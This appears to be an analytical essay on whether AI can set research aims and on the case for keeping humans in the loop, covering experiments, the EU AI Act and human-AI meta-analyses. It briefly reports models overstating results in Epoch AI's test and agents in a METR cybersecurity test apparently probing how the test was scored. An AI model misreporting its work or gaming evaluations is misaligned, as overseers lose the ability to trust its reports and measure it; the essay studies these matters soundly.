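In most experimental research, much of the skill lies in choosing the next experiment and deciding what to conclude from it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tried to measure that skill separately from programming. It gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran every experiment. The study compared the model's work with the best attempt at each task from a group of 24 human experts. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as those attempts did.

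The result is impressive because the model was compared with the best expert on each task rather than the average one. The efficiency of AI models on the test had also doubled about every three months since December 2025. But eight tasks are a small sample, and using computing power efficiently is only one part of judgment. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, so the test could not show whether the model would have picked good ones.

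In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI set a task that depended more on having a new idea. It asked two models to invent an AI training method that would match a recent human one they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already had knowledge of the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

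These findings are compatible with the results of *TasteVal*, since a researcher can be good at choosing experiments to investigate a question and still fail to come up with a method worth testing. The studies also used different models, which may account for some of the gap. The models in Epoch AI's test also overstated their results when they wrote them up, which seems more worrying for evaluation because a person who relied on those reports would have overrated the methods.

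In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work on two questions from research not yet published, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers judged the finished work and rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often this would happen. Researchers may be hard on a rival answer to their own question, but they are also the people best placed to notice what is wrong with it.

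Google DeepMind's figures come from everyday work rather than a test. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…* (2026) reported that by October 2026 AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This looks much like Licklider's division, with the machine producing and the person directing. However, the 88 percent includes both changes that an engineer redesigned and changes that needed only a small correction, so it shows how often people took part but very little about how much judgment they supplied.

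### Final and intermediate aims

Licklider gave people the job of setting goals without separating the purpose of a project from the smaller targets on the way to it. AI has taken over far more of the job of setting the smaller targets than of choosing the purpose. In all the cases above, people supplied the final aim. Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis himself, researchers assigned the tasks in the tests, and people had posed the spanning-tree and 3-SAT problems decades before a model solved them.

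Models now choose many of the intermediate aims. Opus 5.5 decided which experiments to run in *TasteVal*, and Claude chose much of the route through the later stages of the Riemann proof. Claude went further in the work that Anthropic described in August. It could not fulfill the request about the Riemann hypothesis, but along the way it found a new result about the zeta function, the function at the center of the hypothesis. Anthropic called this an "unintended byproduct" of the request. Claude offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians then examined the work to see what was new.

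The person who sets the final aim therefore controls less of the project than a computer user did in 1960. This is usually why the system is useful, since someone who had to approve every intermediate aim in a proof of 17 million lines would never finish. But an agent can also do a lot of work toward an aim its user did not intend. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026) that agents in a cybersecurity test had pursued an aim nobody had given them, which was apparently to learn how the test was scored.

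## The division as an argument for keeping a human in the loop

Companies and governments want a human in the loop partly because agents can pursue aims nobody gave them. The case for this often resembles Licklider's division, but it usually combines three arguments that need different kinds of support. The argument from judgment is that people make better decisions than machines. The argument from error is that a person will catch the machine's mistakes and handle situations its designers didn't foresee. The argument from authority is that certain decisions belong to a person, who must answer for them.

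The arguments from judgment and error are about results, so experiments can test them. If either is right, a person and a machine together should do better than the machine alone. To justify using the pair instead of the better of the two alone, experiments also need to show synergy, not just augmentation.

The argument from authority holds even where the machine is more skilled than the person. A court clerk who predicted reoffending better than the judge would not gain the right to pass sentence, because the law gives that power to the judge, who has to give reasons and whom a higher court can overrule. But the argument holds only if the person really has the power to refuse.

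### Where the arguments appear now

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, quotes Licklider's division of goals, hypotheses, criteria and evaluations, and calls the partnership "co-equal". The term overstates the computer's role, since Licklider gave people the goals and the criteria. Tong contrasts him with the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who rejects the idea of AI "teammates" and wants powerful tools that leave it clear who is responsible. Shneiderman argues that a system can combine high levels of automation and human control. In Tong's example, a digital camera measures the light and steadies the image while the photographer controls the picture, so the photographer's authority doesn't depend on measuring light better than the camera.

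Other proposals resemble Licklider's less closely. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, leave goals, norms and value judgments to people and give large-scale pattern recognition to AI. This division is close to his, but they derive it from theories in which thinking extends beyond the brain into tools and other people.

Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, trace their view to the history of human-computer interaction. They accept that automation is sometimes good, but think too much AI research aims at replacing people and too little at working with them. They want "white box" agents that show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties, so that a person can step in partway through a task. They imagine a world without open-source software, where coding agents learned to produce finished programs that nobody could read, and think such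 agents would have replaced software engineers instead of amplifying their abilities. They also want agents fast enough for conversation, because a person can at best delegate to an agent that takes 20 minutes to answer each question. Licklider had much the same complaint about batch processing. The essay is a research agenda, though, and it remains to be seen whether such agents would produce better work.

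In law and company policy, the link to Licklider is only a resemblance. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit and policing. Their providers must design them so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
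- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop

The article's stated aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so it relies mainly on the argument from error. The power to override also supports the argument from authority.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due in August 2026 for systems in the fields that the Act lists as high-risk, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the date to December 2, 2027. The duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products start on August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only a standard on quality management had been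 published.

Microsoft's argument rests more on human authority. Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) for comment in September. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that the draft's overriding objective is for people to keep meaningful control over AI. The draft bars the company's own models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft thus accepts worse results to preserve human control, which makes little sense if people are kept involved only to improve results. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training, and planned for a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

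### Whether a person improves the result

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest early test of the arguments from judgment and error. It pooled 370 measured effects from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

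| Comparison | Difference | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

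On average, the experiments found augmentation but not synergy. The gain in creative tasks could be due to chance, since only 34 of the effects came from such tasks. The last two rows matter most for keeping a human in the loop, because the human-AI pair outperformed either partner alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

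One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent and the pair 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the pair 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine, which is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it.

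These results come from studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which tested older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant that the problem was fading. But the October 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which covers generative AI and almost entirely different studies, again found that the human-AI pair did worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 without the 8 outliers among the 54 relevant experiments.

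The newer analysis also found that pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Licklider proposed a similar division, which differs from having a person approve finished answers. The earlier meta-analysis had found only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The 2026 finding is exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed from the others in other ways.

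### How a careful reviewer can lower accuracy

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A reviewer checks every answer, corrects half of the 10 errors, and wrongly reverses 10 percent of the 90 right answers. The reviewer has added 5 right answers and removed 9, so accuracy falls from 90 percent to 86.

This reviewer is reasonably careful, catching half of the errors and leaving nine out of ten right answers alone. But the AI produces nine right answers for every wrong one, so the reviewer introduces more errors than they fix.

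In general, if the AI is right a share *a* of the time, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and reverses a share *r* of its right answers, review raises accuracy only when

*r* < *c*(1 − *a*) / *a*

If an AI is right 90 percent of the time and a reviewer corrects half its errors, the review improves accuracy only if the reviewer wrongly reverses fewer than about 5.6 percent of the right answers. If the AI is 99 percent accurate, that limit falls to about 0.5 percent, and a reviewer who reversed 10 percent of the right answers would lower accuracy to 89.6 percent. A reviewer who improves the results now can therefore make them worse once the AI is more accurate, even if the reviewer's own skill hasn't declined.

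The same arithmetic explains the results for the hotel reviews and the birds. People spoiled more of the AI's answers than they fixed on the hotel reviews, by 4 in every 100, but fixed more than they spoiled on the birds, by 17 in every 100.

### A judge and a screening program

Laboratory tasks may be a poor guide to how professionals make decisions that matter. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person on a signed promise or requires a cash deposit. A scoring formula used the person's age and criminal history to predict whether they would miss a court date or commit a new crime, and recommended one of the two options. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

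The advice reduced how often the judge's decision differed from the formula's recommendation, from about 30 percent of cases to about 25 percent. But it did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the judge's overrides of the formula were not reliably correct.

The formula would have done worse alone, mainly because it would have required cash from more people who could safely have gone free. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts, was also harsher than the judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues could estimate only a range for this comparison, because neither system decided real cases and nobody can observe how a person who was required to pay would have behaved if released without paying.

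The study supports the argument from judgment against that formula and that model, but it shows no sign of synergy. It covers only one county and 1,891 cases, about 40 percent of those in the trial, and neither system's results show how the AI of late 2026 would perform. Results from other courts look similar so far. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on judges and found that AI aids had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

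A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women got better results from breast cancer screening by changing how mammograms were read. Ordinarily, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores, with the software's marks to help them. Gommers and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…* (2026) that the AI group's radiologists detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, against 73.8 percent for two radiologists without AI. False alarms did not increase, and interim results had shown that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44 percent.

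This is strong evidence that a redesigned division can beat the old human one. It isn't evidence of synergy, because no group relied on the AI alone. The benefit to patients is less certain than the detection figures suggest. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance, and some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm.

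The yes-or-no example shows why directing a person's attention can help. Suppose the AI flagged its 20 least certain answers, and 8 of its 10 errors were among them. The same reviewer, checking only those 20, would correct 4 errors and wrongly change about 1 of the 12 right answers. Accuracy would rise to about 93 percent instead of falling to 86. This depends on the AI being less certain about the answers it is likely to get wrong, and the reviewer would never see the other 2 errors.

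### What average accuracy leaves out

Defenders of human review can rightly answer that average accuracy is the wrong measure, since it counts a rare disaster the same as a trivial slip. Suppose an error the reviewer could have corrected does *k* times as much harm as a wrongful reversal. In the original example, 5 corrections outweigh 9 reversals if *k* is above 1.8. With the 99 percent accurate AI and the same reviewer, *k* has to be above about 20. Many decisions would meet that threshold. For example, shutting down a chemical plant unnecessarily wastes some production, while failing to shut it down in time may kill people.

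But this calculation assumes that the reviewer still catches half of the errors when only 1 answer in 100 is wrong. Bainbridge's work on operators who watch reliable machines suggests that the reviewer would stop paying attention and catch fewer. If they caught only 1 error in 20, *k* would have to be about 200. A reviewer who had almost stopped checking answers would probably also reverse fewer right ones, and so do less harm.

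Another reply is that accuracy can't settle a dispute about values. In the bail study, Ben-Michael and colleagues asked how bad an unnecessary demand for cash would have to be, compared with a wrongful release, before the evidence clearly favored the judge over the formula. It had to be at least 1.63 times as bad when the concern was a missed court date, but only 0.35 times as bad when the concern was a new violent crime. A county can't determine by experiment which ratio to use, and it is reasonable to want people who answer to the public to choose it.

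However, the approval of individual cases may be the wrong stage for making that choice. The Dane County recommendation reflected local resources and tolerance for risk before it reached the judge. A judge who simply accepted it would be carrying out a decision about values that someone else made when setting up the formula. Control over values therefore requires a say in how the system weighs its errors, which the power to accept or reject its output doesn't provide.

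The strongest reply is accountability, because better AI doesn't weaken it. A defendant can ask a judge for reasons and appeal against them. But a person can only answer for a decision they were able to change. A reviewer with thirty seconds per case, no view of the evidence and a manager who objects to delays is responsible for decisions they don't control. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns against keeping a human only "ceremonially" in the loop. Even a reviewer with enough time can end up approving cases as a formality if they hand their judgment to the machine without reflection, which Gutoreva and colleagues call "cognitive surrender".

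Accuracy targets can make this worse. In the original example, a reviewer who approves everything scores 90 percent, while the one who thinks about each answer scores 86. An employer who rewards accuracy or speed will train reviewers to approve. Article 14 would require that overseers be able to reject an output, but a reviewer could still go years without rejecting one.

The Dane County judge had real authority to override the recommendations and departed from about a quarter of them, although the advice did not make the decisions more accurate. An override rate alone proves little, since a reviewer who reversed answers at random would also have one. It helps to know whether the overrides were right, and reviewers need to know this too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the 2024 meta-analysis and found tentative evidence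 of better results where people learned how their decisions had turned out. AI explanations were associated with synergy when people also got this feedback, and with losses when they did not.

Many reviewers never learn whether their decisions were right. A judge, for example, can't find out how someone held in jail would have behaved if free. An organization can still mix cases with known answers in with the real ones. Airport security services do this by adding images of fake weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and checking whether the screeners stop those bags.
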